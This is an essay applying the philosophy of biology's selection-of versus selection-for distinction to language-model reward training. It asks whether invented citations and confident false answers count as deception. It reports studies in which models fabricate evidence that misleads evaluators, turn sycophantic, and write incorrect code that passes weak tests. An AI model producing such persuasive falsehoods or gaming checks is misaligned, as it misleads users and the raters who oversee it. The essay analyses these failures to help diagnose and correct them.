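# Selection of and selection for deceptive features in language-model training

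## The question and the training process behind it

Language models are programs that produce text, including the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them partly with rewards. People or programs score a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent. A model trained this way sometimes gives answers that are false but easy to believe. Such an answer can be false, confident, long and agreeable at once, and the reward applies to the answer as a whole. Philosophers of biology face a similar problem in evolution. They speak of selection *for* a trait when the trait's own effects explain its spread, and of selection *of* a trait whenever it becomes more common, for whatever reason. The same distinction applies to the features of a rewarded answer.

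Suppose a developer pays someone to compare pairs of answers, and one pair is about the greatest depth of Loch Ness. One answer says the loch is 410 metres deep and credits the figure to a 2009 sonar survey by two named geologists. The figure is wrong and the survey does not exist. The other answer says, correctly, that the depth is probably around 230 metres and that published figures differ a little. The rater has a long queue, looks nothing up, and picks the 410-metre answer. Training then makes answers like it more probable. Was the answer rewarded for being false, or only for sounding confident?

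The rater did not want a wrong figure and would have picked the confident answer just as readily if the figure had been correct and the survey real. This suggests that the falsehood only accompanied the features the rater liked. But citing a survey probably made the answer more persuasive, and a model with no real survey to cite could get that effect only by inventing one.

The pair is imaginary, though real cases come close to it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. One question asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. After reward training, the model chose the wrong option, an increase in publishers' funds, and supported it with quotations full of made-up statistics about gains to national economies. The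 evaluator agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model had also made up evidence before reward training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found it less convincing. Wen and colleagues read these examples closely but did not count them. The examples suggest that the model kept making up evidence after reward training and that the evidence became more convincing.

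Raters have some reason to judge answers by tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' unhedged answers were wrong 40.2 per cent of the time and their hedged answers 64.0 per cent, so a rater who always preferred the unhedged answer would probably do slightly better than chance. But a confident tone proves little, since 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers carried no hedge, and the rule fails on the Loch Ness pair. Earlier research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that a confident tone raises readers' trust even in wrong answers and that hedging lowers it. To separate the effect of tone from the effect of error, *Critical or Compliant?* gave explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone at random, whether or not they contained an error.

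### What counts as a deceptive feature

A feature is any property that an answer can have or lack, such as being false, being long or citing a source. A feature is *deceptive* if it tends to leave readers with a false belief, as the invented survey and a wrong figure stated flatly both do. Falsity alone is not enough, because an answer can be too garbled for any reader to believe. Confidence is a less clear case, because a confident tone makes readers more likely to accept whatever the answer says, true or false. A false figure stated confidently is a *persuasive falsehood*, meaning false content presented so that a reader is likely to accept it.

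This definition does not require intention, so the model need not represent the true depth of the loch or try to influence anyone's beliefs. Several studies of these failures also leave intention out. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they found "unintended" sophistry, meaning that the developers did not set out to train a misleading model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measures how often models invent references and makes no claim of strategic deception, which would require a model to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) takes the same approach to sycophancy, the endorsement of a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. It measures how strongly answers agree with a false belief conveyed by the prompt, whatever produces the agreement.

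### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called *pretraining*, a computer works through a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to input) so that the model gives a high probability to whatever comes next. A prediction counts as good if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the start of an entry about the 2009 calendar. Tülu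 3, a Llama model that researchers trained further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Instruction tuning comes next. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same method as in pretraining. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for later ones, used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million. From here, it helps to think of the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. If it is asked for the depth of Loch Ness a hundred times, its wording will vary, and perhaps its figure too. Ninety answers might give about 230 metres with some hedging, while three give 410 metres and cite an invented survey. The *base policy* is the policy before any reward is applied.

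A rater then reads two answers to one prompt and records which is better. Lambert observes that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and developers often let a language model do the judging. Even when raters can choose among eight grades of preference, training commonly uses only which answer won. The record of the Loch Ness comparison therefore contains the prompt, the two answers and which one was preferred, but not why. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) remark in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who had it. The preferred answer may also be wrong, because raters choose the better of the two answers they are given, and both may be wrong.

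With enough comparisons, researchers can estimate what raters respond to. Hou and colleagues did this for citations, using 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. With length, content and other measured features held fixed, an answer's win rate fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which its citations outnumbered its rival's. In a smaller set of comparisons, raters also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. All these raters had access to the cited sources, whereas the Loch Ness rater checked nothing, so the results may not apply to that case. They do show that raters don't always favor an answer for having citations, real or invented.

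Raters are too slow to judge every answer that training produces, so developers train a *reward model* to score answers in their place. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a small addition that outputs one number for a whole answer. Developers train it on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, until the answers raters preferred tend to get higher scores than the ones they rejected. It can then score answers that no rater has seen. It does this without looking anything up, so its scores depend on whichever features of the text distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones in the comparisons.

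Naboulsi built a deliberately crude scorer to see what this could lead to. It used four surface features of citations, including their number and whether they followed a standard format, but no information about whether the sources existed. Naboulsi fitted it on one family of models and tested it on another, where it preferred the finished model's answers to the pretrained model's in 86 per cent of pairs. This preference almost disappeared among pairs with equal numbers of citations, so the scorer was rewarding the number of citations rather than a scholarly look. Real reward models need not behave this way. Hou and colleagues tested four language models as judges, and the only one trained specifically as a reward model was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation increase in the answer's citations.

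The last step is *preference training*, which developers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. In the standard version, each answer gets one score, and the algorithm has to spread that score over the words of the answer and the parameters behind them. This is the problem of credit assignment.

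If the reward model scores the 410-metre answer above the hedged ones, training might raise that answer's share of responses from three in a hundred to thirty. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the process, in which training only shifts probability among answers that the base policy could already give. They find that training amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create one, and that it has almost no effect where the base policy nearly always answers the same way. If the base policy never invented surveys, this idealised training could not make it start. Actual training changes parameters that many answers share, so the analysis is only an approximate guide.

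The reward model's score can keep rising after the answers have stopped getting better. One common symptom Lambert lists is long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful. Another is sycophancy. In April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a user told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied with admiration. According to Lambert, preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive or confident relative to being accurate.

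### Checks in place of raters

Reward can come from a program instead of anyone's preference. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, divides the work after pretraining into three parts: supervised fine-tuning (mainly instruction tuning) teaches form, preference training teaches taste using a learned judge, and training with verifiable rewards teaches judgement using a program. The program may compare the model's final answer with a stored one, or run a unit test, which feeds an input to code the model wrote and checks the output. Many developers combine these methods. Tülu 3, for example, went through preference training on about a million pairs of answers, then a smaller round of training on checkable problems, mostly mathematics.

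A program that compared the stated depth of Loch Ness with a reference value would give the 410-metre answer no marks, however confident it sounded. It would give full marks to an answer that stated 230 metres and credited the figure to an invented survey. An automatic check rewards the feature it tests, but other features of the answer, such as the false citation, can be selected along with it.

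Wen and colleagues saw something similar in programming. They had noticed that human evaluators rely on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. To imitate this, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. After training, the model wrote incorrect programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests, which had not been used in training. Shapira and colleagues would class this kind of bias as a failure of specification, because a properly written check should distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A bias in a reward learned from raters, by contrast, reflects the raters' preferences.

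### What turns on the answer

For some theorists, whether the 410-metre answer is deceptive depends on how answers like it became common. Accounts of deception that do not require intention need another way to distinguish deceiving from being wrong. One candidate is function, on which a signal deceives if misleading its receiver is part of why signals of that kind spread. On such an account, the answer is deceptive if the falsehood earned reward by misleading raters, even though nobody intended it to deceive. It is only a mistake if the reward went to confidence and the wrong figure happened to accompany it.

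The remedy also depends on the cause. If raters favour confidence as such, the fault lies in the comparisons, and developers could give raters more time, access to sources, or instructions to mark down certainty that the answer does not support. If raters mostly prefer true answers but the reward model rewards citations even when they are fake, the remedy is to add comparisons in which an answer with a fake citation loses. Shapira and colleagues propose intervening later still, by subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to keep preference training from increasing sycophancy.

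The fault may also arise before training uses any reward. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve models at successive stages of training. On questions about real but rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from about 5 per cent in pretrained models to about 57 per cent in finished ones (from 8 to 45 per cent after three more models were added). Most of the rise had occurred by the end of instruction tuning, before training used any raters' comparisons. Compared with pretrained models, the odds of a fabricated citation were ten times as high after instruction tuning and seventeen times as high after preference training. Part of the rise is due to pretrained models seldom citing anything. In one family, 5 per cent of the pretrained model's answers contained a citation, against 76 per cent of the finished model's.

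Wen and colleagues have evidence that the reward still matters. When they rewarded a model for actual correctness instead of predicted human ratings, its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The two findings are compatible, because Wen and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to imitate good answers and measured how convincing its errors were, whereas Naboulsi counted inventions whether or not they convinced anyone. Naboulsi adds that showing that the reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not attempt.

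A check against a reference value would remove the wrong figure for the loch whichever diagnosis is correct. But if raters are rewarding confidence, the policy will still sound certain on all the questions for which developers have no check.

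## Selection of and selection for

Whether the Loch Ness rater rewarded a false figure or only a confident tone is a question about causes. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction for such questions and explained it with a child's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of spaced discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Inside are balls of different sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. Sober's *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010) describes the toy again, with the largest balls red, the middle-sized ones yellow and the smallest green. If someone turns the cylinder upside down and shakes it, all the balls fall to one end. If they then turn it the right way up and shake it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls settle in the middle and the green balls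 reach the bottom.

The balls at the bottom are both small and green, so there has been selection *of* small balls and *of* green balls. But a ball gets through the holes because of its size, not its colour, so there has been selection *for* being small but not *for* being green.

Later writers often change the details of Sober's example. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) makes the small balls red, and *Against Darwinism*, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replaces the large and small balls with round and square pebbles. Sober varied the colours himself. In another text from 1984, partly reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), the smallest balls are black and the next smallest pink. That text also summarises the distinction: "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects."

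According to Sober, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait are fitter on average than organisms without it, where fitness is the ability to survive and reproduce (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). In a language model, there is selection of false answers if training makes them more common, and selection for falsehood if they become more common because being false helps them earn reward.

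There can be selection of a feature that lowers success, because the average success of answers with that feature also depends on the other features they tend to have. Suppose a rater gives confident answers 8 points if true and 6 if false, and hedged answers 4 if true and 2 if false. A false answer then scores two points less than a true one in the same tone. But if the base policy produces only confident false answers and hedged true ones, its false answers average 6 points and its true answers 4. Training then makes false answers more common, even though the rater marks falsehood down.

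Hearts are the usual biological example. Suppose only some organisms in a population have hearts. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, so the organisms that pump blood are exactly those that thump. Some generations later, every organism has a heart, so pumping and thumping have become equally common. The thumpers had more offspring on average than the silent organisms because their hearts pumped blood. The thump was a free-rider, a feature that becomes more common only because it accompanies one that there is selection for.

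Sober defines a trait as an *adaptation* for a task if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it performed that task. Hearts, for example, are adaptations for pumping blood. Whether a trait is an adaptation depends on its history, whereas there can be selection for a trait in the present generation, before it has spread. Sea turtles dig their nests with their forelegs, which helps them reproduce, but the legs are not an adaptation for digging because the turtles' ancestors had legs long before any turtle nested on a beach.

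### How free-riders spread

Selection for one trait can also spread another, commonly in one of two ways. In *pleiotropy*, a single gene has more than one effect. If one effect is helpful and another is useless or harmful, selection for the helpful effect can make both more common. In *genetic linkage*, two genes lie close together on a chromosome and so tend to be inherited together. Selection for one can then spread the other, a process called hitchhiking. The reshuffling of chromosomes between generations sometimes separates linked genes, but it cannot separate two effects of the same gene.

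Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a harmful free-rider in a flour beetle. Males with enlarged jaws fight better and so mate more often. The genes behind large jaws also tend to produce a small abdomen in both sexes, and a female with a small abdomen carries fewer eggs. Selection for large jaws in males can therefore spread small abdomens, despite selection against them in females.

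Both mechanisms have rough counterparts in reward training. An answer's tone and the figure it states receive a single score, much as neighbouring genes share a chromosome. If the policy also produces confident answers with correct figures, comparisons that include those answers can separate a confident tone from a false figure. A parameter that affects many kinds of answer is more like a pleiotropic gene. Adjusting it to make one kind of answer more likely may also change the others, regardless of the scores they would have received.

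There can also be selection for a trait that never spreads. In a case from Sober's 1984 book, which Jeler discusses, one type of organism resists predators well and the other resists disease well. The advantages cancel exactly, so neither type becomes more common. There is still selection for both kinds of resistance, since each type would die out if it lost its own protection. Similarly, false answers might gain reward by being persuasive and lose the same amount by sometimes failing a check. Their share would stay the same after training, even though falsehood had both raised and lowered their reward.

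### The definition and the test

People often apply Sober's definition by asking what would have happened to a ball with different features. A ball that was small but not green would still have reached the bottom, but a ball that was green but not small would not. Artiga treats these counterfactuals as a method for finding the cause. The sorting is selection for size because a ball's size causally affects where it ends up.

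Artiga applies the method to an example from the philosophers Goode and Griffiths. A polar bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy. Selection would still have favoured a warm coat that was light, and would not have favoured a heavy one that let in the cold. The thick coat therefore spread because of selection for warmth, and its weight was a by-product. The method works only for features that can occur without each other, so it cannot compare being red with being coloured. Philosophers disagree about which descriptions of a trait are related as red and coloured are.

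Even with separable features, the method can give the wrong result. Suppose a rater accepts any answer that either cites a source or gives an exact figure, and the 410-metre answer does both. It would still have won with only one of these features, so removing them one at a time makes each look like a free-rider, yet it would have lost with neither. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Sober grants that it may be a problem for the view that an effect would never have happened without its cause, and concludes that philosophers may need to state the relevant counterfactuals more carefully. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, reports that Birch raised a similar problem in a neighbouring debate about what natural selection can explain.

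Features may also matter only in combination. A rater might trust an exact figure only if the answer cites a source for it, and pay attention to a source only if it supports an exact figure. The answer would then win with both features and lose if either were removed. The reward cannot be divided between the figure and the citation, because the rater was responding to the combination. An invented survey might likewise impress raters only in an answer that already sounds confident. Fodor makes the same point about organisms. Whole organisms win or lose in nature, and whether a trait helps can depend on the organism's other traits.

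A single feature can also help in one way and hurt in another. Jeler discusses experiments by Candolin on a water boatman, an aquatic insect whose males have a broad, clawlike segment on each front leg. Females preferred males with large segments, but large segments were a handicap in contests between males. If those effects cancelled, changing the size of the segments would not change a male's mating success, and a test that measured only mating success would miss both effects. Jeler suggests that a trait should count as a cause if it contributes to success by some route, even if its effect by another route cancels that contribution.

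### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument

Fodor went further and attacked the idea of *selection for* itself, first in *Against Darwinism* and later, with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). The book argues that the theory of natural selection needs the idea but cannot account for it. Fodor begins by noting that anyone who selects elephants also selects animals that live in Africa, if that is where elephants live. But elephants may have been selected for their big ears without being selected for living in Africa, even if exactly the same animals had both features. Features that belong to exactly the same individuals are *coextensive*, like pumping and thumping in the heart example. Being a fly and being a small black dot might also be coextensive for the prey of Fodor's frog.

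Sober sets out the argument in four premises, illustrated here with the heart. First, if there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then certain counterfactuals must be true, such as that pumping would have spread even in organisms whose hearts were silent. Second, such counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about selection for. Third, natural selection has no mind. Fourth, there are no laws about selection for. If all four are true, there was never selection for pumping without selection for thumping.

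Fodor argues that an agent's intentions can determine which trait is selected for. In his example, a grandmother breeds zinnias to sell. The flowers that fetch the best price also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind. If the flowers with elaborate roots had sold badly, she would have stopped choosing them. Laws could also determine which trait is selected for, because they cover cases that never occur. But Fodor doubts that any laws govern which traits win, because the result depends so heavily on circumstances. Green skin hides an animal on a green background but not on a brown one, and large size can make it harder to escape.

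Sober accepts that claims about "selection for" imply counterfactuals and that natural selection has no mind, but he rejects the premise that there are no laws. He replies that dependence on circumstances does not show that there are none. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else with mass, yet there is a law of gravity. He also gives an example of a generalisation about "selection for", the biologist R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if 100 males and 50 females have 200 offspring, the average male has two and the average female has four. If mating is random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters, parents who produce daughters will then have more grandchildren than parents who produce sons. Whenever males are in the majority, there is therefore selection for producing daughters.

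Sober thinks that Fisher's model is a mathematical truth when stated carefully, so some philosophers would not call it a law. He argues that the argument fails either way. If laws must be refutable by observation, then Fisher's model supports counterfactuals without being a law, so it is false that only minds or laws can make those counterfactuals true. If laws can be mathematical truths, then there are laws about selection for.

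Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also want a theory of what all cases of selection for have in common. They compare the search for one to a search for laws of getting rich, which people do by inheritance, skill, luck and robbery. Sober agrees that little can be said about what every case shares, but thinks a theory can do without such an account. Physics has separate laws for the sources of gravitational and electrical force, and a common set of laws for how forces affect a body's motion. Evolutionary theory can likewise have one model for sex ratios, another for altruism, and general principles about how selection changes a population.

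In their reply to critics in the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that the comparison with gravity fails. The law of gravity needs only masses and distances, whereas a law of fitness would need a separate term for every kind of creature and environment. This is a reason to doubt a single law covering all traits, but not a model as narrow as Fisher's.

Sober also questions the premise that only minds or laws could support the counterfactuals. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that a historian can explain Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo by the mud that prevented a cavalry charge, without any laws about mud or battles. Sober asks why a claim that pumping blood caused hearts to spread could not be true in the same way.

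Fodor had already conceded that, in the case of the toy, "what grounds the counterfactuals in Sober's example is the structure of the mechanism". The holes let round pebbles through and stop square ones, so a round pebble of another colour would have passed. This is a third way to make the counterfactuals true, without an agent or a law of selection. Sober concludes that there is a fact about what the toy selects for, and that mechanisms in nature could determine what is selected for in the same way. Fodor argued instead that if the mechanism determines this, there will be as many accounts of selection as there are mechanisms, and no general theory. That conclusion is compatible with selection for pumping blood, and it poses little difficulty for reward training, where the question is about one known mechanism.

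The toy leaves out something important about evolution. Fodor remarked that it involves no competition and would sort a single marble just as well. Luque objects that it is only a filter and replaces it with a computer game in which every ball copies itself. In each generation a blue ball produces two copies and a red ball of the same size produces one. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. No ball has disappeared, so this is selection for colour without filtering. Preference training is closer to this game than to the toy, because it mostly changes how often each kind of answer appears.

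Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that whether the toy selects small balls or large ones depends on its user, who may want what falls through, as when sifting flour, or what stays behind, as when panning for gold. Sober answers that he had stipulated that the aim was to reach the bottom. With the opposite aim there would be selection for being large, but still none for colour. Survival and reproduction determine what counts as success in nature, and the reward determines it in preference training. If the reward model scores answers higher for their citations, there is selection for citations, even if the developer wanted accurate answers.

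### What remains of the objection

In the paperback reply, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say it would be preposterous to deny that one of two coextensive traits can cause fitness while the other does not, and they accept that scientists can often find out which one does. They object that natural selection cannot distinguish the two, because it responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and coextensive traits have the same correlation. Selection, as they put it, "can't run experiments". Sober agrees that coextensive traits always rise or fall together. But he thinks it is inconsistent to accept that one trait causes reproductive success and deny that there is selection for it, because selection for a trait just is the trait's causing reproductive success.

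Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that this definition makes the theory empty. If "there was selection for pumping" means that pumping caused success, then the fact that pumping caused success cannot explain why there was selection for pumping, just as John's being a bachelor cannot explain why he is unmarried. They are right about this, but biologists mainly want to explain why hearts are now common, and the fact that pumping blood helped earlier organisms to reproduce does explain that. The explanation does not require natural selection to recognise which effect of the heart was useful.

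Likewise, a training algorithm that receives one score for a whole answer may be unable to identify which feature caused the score, but there can still be a fact about which feature did.

### Finding the cause by experiment

All sides agree that experiments can separate a cause from the things that occur with it. In Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's example, someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by trying whisky without ice and then ice water without whisky. Sober replies that biologists can do the same with selection. They could muffle a heart's sound without stopping it from pumping, or stop it from pumping while it still makes the sound, and compare how well the animals survive and reproduce. Selection has no mind, but the experimenter can still learn from the results which trait makes the difference.

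Genetics allows a more exact test. If two genes always occur together in a wild population, researchers can disable one in a group of laboratory animals, the other in a second group, and both in a third. When either gene alone is enough, only disabling both will show an effect. Comparing all three groups with unaltered animals also reveals genes that help only in combination.

Experiments on living animals are weaker evidence about the past than about the present, since the animals and their surroundings may have changed. This matters to a biologist who wants to know why hearts first evolved. Sober notes that it makes no difference to the argument of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, which would rule out "selection for" in present populations too.

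Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini suggest that when people do the selecting, we can simply ask them what they selected for. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got animals with curly tails, floppy ears and patchy coats, and they can say which traits they wanted. Raters' answers may be less reliable, since they may not know their own reasons, and a reward model trained on many people's choices may score answers by features that none of them would mention.

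A developer can instead make altered versions of the Loch Ness answer. One version corrects the figure and keeps the confident tone, another keeps the wrong figure and adds hedges, and a third does both. If correcting the figure doesn't change the score in either tone, the score did not depend on the figure being false. A developer who has kept the reward model can use it to score the altered answers, whereas a biologist cannot bring back the predators and diseases of a vanished population. The invented survey is harder to test this way, because deleting it also shortens the answer and may make it sound less certain. A fair comparison needs a real survey that gives the same figure, described at the same length and in the same tone.

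## Deception as a function, and why the distinction matters to it

A developer could score altered versions of the Loch Ness answer to learn which of its features earned the reward. Whether the answer was deceptive also depends on how deception is defined. On the traditional definition, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to believe something false, so a person who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake misleads the stranger without deceiving them. But an insect that looks like a twig has no intentions, and researchers disagree about whether language models have any.

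Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception by function instead of intention. They call a state deceptive if and only if it has the etiological function of causing misinformation and does cause it. "State" covers anything from a wing pattern to a spoken sentence. A trait's *etiological function* is the effect that explains, through past selection or design, why the trait exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood but not of making a thumping sound. A screwdriver has the function of driving screws because someone made it for that purpose, even if no one ever uses it.

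Both conditions are necessary. If a bird recognises a stick insect and eats it, the insect's shape still has the function of misleading birds, but it has not deceived that bird. Similarly, a reader who looks up the 2009 sonar survey and finds that it doesn't exist has not been deceived.

### Fireflies and capuchins

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and females of their own species flash back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the reply and eat the males that approach. The imitation became common because males mistook a predator for a mate, so causing that mistake is its function. This makes the imitation deceptive, even if the *Photuris* female doesn't know what the male takes her for.

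Tufted capuchin monkeys warn one another of predators with alarm calls. Suppose a capuchin mistakes a shadow for a predator and calls. The others flee from nothing, and they are as mistaken as the male firefly. But capuchins have alarm calls because the calls were accurate often enough, so causing false alarms is not their function. Artiga and Paternotte count this as an error.

Low-ranking capuchins also give alarm calls when they have seen no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. These calls sound the same as real alarms, so the function must belong to something narrower than the call, such as calling near food that a dominant monkey controls. If monkeys call in this situation because it draws their rivals away, the behavior is deceptive, whether it comes from natural selection or from the monkey's intention.

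Similarly, a language model may earn reward for stating exact figures in general because the figures are often right. That leaves open why it states an exact figure, or cites a survey, when it has no basis for doing so. Making these unsupported claims could have a different function from stating exact figures in general, just as the capuchin's call near food has a different function from its call near a predator.

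Philosophers have also extended the account to people who mislead others without meaning to. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the plant belladonna to widen their pupils and look more beautiful. Pupils widen when people look at someone who attracts them, so the women may have looked beautiful partly because they seemed attracted to whoever was looking at them. They did not know this. If that false impression explains why the extract worked, then its function was to mislead, although nobody intended to mislead. If people simply find large pupils beautiful, the extract had no deceptive function.

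### Defining deception by who gains

Biologists usually separate deception from error by asking who gains. Artiga and Paternotte take as their main example the definition that the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave in 2010, in a version reconstructed by McWhirter. It starts from a measure of how much a signal *m* says about a state of the world *q*:

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [P(*q* given *m*) / P(*q*)]

The measure is zero if the signal leaves the probability of the state unchanged. A signal carries *misinformation* if it raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one, or lowers the probability of the actual state. Suppose one patch of grass in a hundred holds a *Photinus* female, and 80 per cent of *Photinus*-style replies come from such females and the rest from *Photuris*. A reply then raises the probability of a mate from 0.01 to 0.8, so it carries log₂(0.8/0.01), or about 6.3 bits.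 When the reply comes from a *Photuris* female, those 6.3 bits are misinformation.

A mistaken alarm call also carries misinformation, so Skyrms adds two conditions. Signals of this type must regularly leave the sender better off and the receiver worse off than if the receiver had done what was best for it given the facts. A male firefly that knew the facts would stay away, and the *Photuris* female would go without her meal.

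Artiga and Paternotte object that people often deceive without gaining anything. They cite experiments by Erat and Gneezy in which some participants told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else more. The one deceived may not lose anything either. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it deceived him, whether or not Nikkie would have gained by attacking.

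They found no real case of an animal's deception harming the deceiver, so their animal examples are invented. In one, a monkey that has spotted a rare predator warns its relatives with the alarm call for a different predator, and exposes itself by calling. A biologist who studies only animals could keep the benefit condition without excluding any known case. The objection is stronger if a single definition should cover both fireflies and white lies, as Artiga and Paternotte hope.

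### What counts as misinformation

Artiga and Paternotte (2017) did not define "misinformation", and Birch, as well as Fallis and Lewis, objected that no obvious definition works. If it means a false belief, and insects have no beliefs, then nothing can deceive an insect. If it means what Skyrms meant, too many things count as deceptive, including many signals that leave two possibilities open. For example, monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. Seeing a monarch raises the probability that a viceroy is present, even though none is, but a bird that learns to avoid both has made no mistake.

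Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply that the receiver must end up in a state that represents the world falsely, as when a bird takes an insect for a twig. A bird that sees a monarch lacks information about which of the two butterflies it is looking at, but it does not represent the world falsely. They must therefore hold that even simple animals represent the world in some way, and they leave other theories to explain how. This is less of a problem in the case of chatbots, because their human readers have beliefs.

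The 2023 definition also requires a deceptive trait to work by being a partial copy of something else, called its model. The model need not be any particular thing. The caterpillar of one moth looks like a snake but not like any known species. The invented sonar survey fits this description well, since it has authors, a date and a method, as a real survey would, without copying any particular one. Artiga and Paternotte also treat lies as copies of what an honest speaker would say.

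### Why free-riding falsehoods count as errors

An effect can be a trait's function only if it helps explain why the trait spread. The functional account therefore depends on *selection for*, in Sober's sense. False answers don't have deception as their function just because they became more common or regularly mislead people.

False answers can become more common during training even when the rater penalizes falsehood, if the rater rewards confidence and the false answers happen to be the confident ones. On this account, such answers are errors rather than deception, even if each one misleads its reader, because misleading is not their function.

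Suppose a rater gives 8 points to a confident answer that cites a survey, real or invented, and 5 points to the same answer without a survey. An answer with an invented survey gets three extra points by making the rater believe in evidence that doesn't exist. If such answers become more common because of those points, their function is to cause that false belief, provided that convincing a rater in this way amounts to misleading one. The wrong depth of 410 metres might still be a free-rider, if the rater would have given the correct depth the same score. The invented survey would then be deceptive and the wrong depth a mistake, though both appear in the same answer.

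It also follows that the same words can be an error at one time and deception at another. The surveys that the base policy invented had not yet earned reward, so reward had given them no function. If training raises the share of answers with invented surveys from 3% to 30% because raters believed them, misleading becomes the surveys' function. Artiga and Paternotte accept the biological version of this. If a sudden mutation made part of a population misuse a signal, they would call the result a collective error, because the misuse did not spread through its effects.

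It is less clear how long selection must act before a function exists. Some critics argue that deceptive traits never last long enough to have functions, since the animals they fool evolve better defences. Artiga and Paternotte reply, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that a trait's function depends on why it has survived in the recent past. On this view, a trait can have a function without being permanent or universal, and so can a kind of answer that the policy gives 30% of the time. But the view doesn't specify how long selection must act, so there may be no exact training step at which an error becomes deception.

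Preference training complicates this, because the policy usually learns from a reward model rather than directly from raters. If the reward model scores invented surveys highly because raters believed similar inventions, misleading people helps explain why the inventions spread. If the raters saw only real surveys and the reward model cannot distinguish invented surveys from real ones, the inventions spread without misleading anyone during training. They could still have the function of misleading if the reward model itself can represent a survey as real. Artiga and Paternotte use "represent" very broadly, but they don't discuss programs of this kind.

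### The same answer under other definitions

Writers on AI often call a definition of deception "functional" when they mean only that it doesn't require intention. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use the word this way in *Alignment of Language Agents*, for a definition they adapt from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. Under this definition, a system deceives someone if they respond to its output in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if X were true, but X is false. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring benefit by the system's training objective, for instance by higher reward. An untrue output that brings the system no benefit counts as an error rather than deception.

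By this definition, the Loch Ness answer deceived the rater. The rater's preference for it would have been sensible if the survey and the figure had been real, and that preference brought the model reward. The answer counts as deceptive whether the false content earned the reward or only accompanied a confident tone that did. Kenton and colleagues defend distinguishing deception from error on practical grounds. Errors have many causes, including chance, whereas developers may be able to prevent deception by changing what benefits the system. But calling the answer deceptive does not identify which feature the developer needs to stop rewarding.

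Such answers also count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition if raters regularly prefer them, would reject them if they knew the facts, and are worse off for preferring them. A rater who cared only about tone would not meet these conditions, because that rater would choose the confident answer even after checking the figure. The model would then gain nothing from the rater's ignorance.

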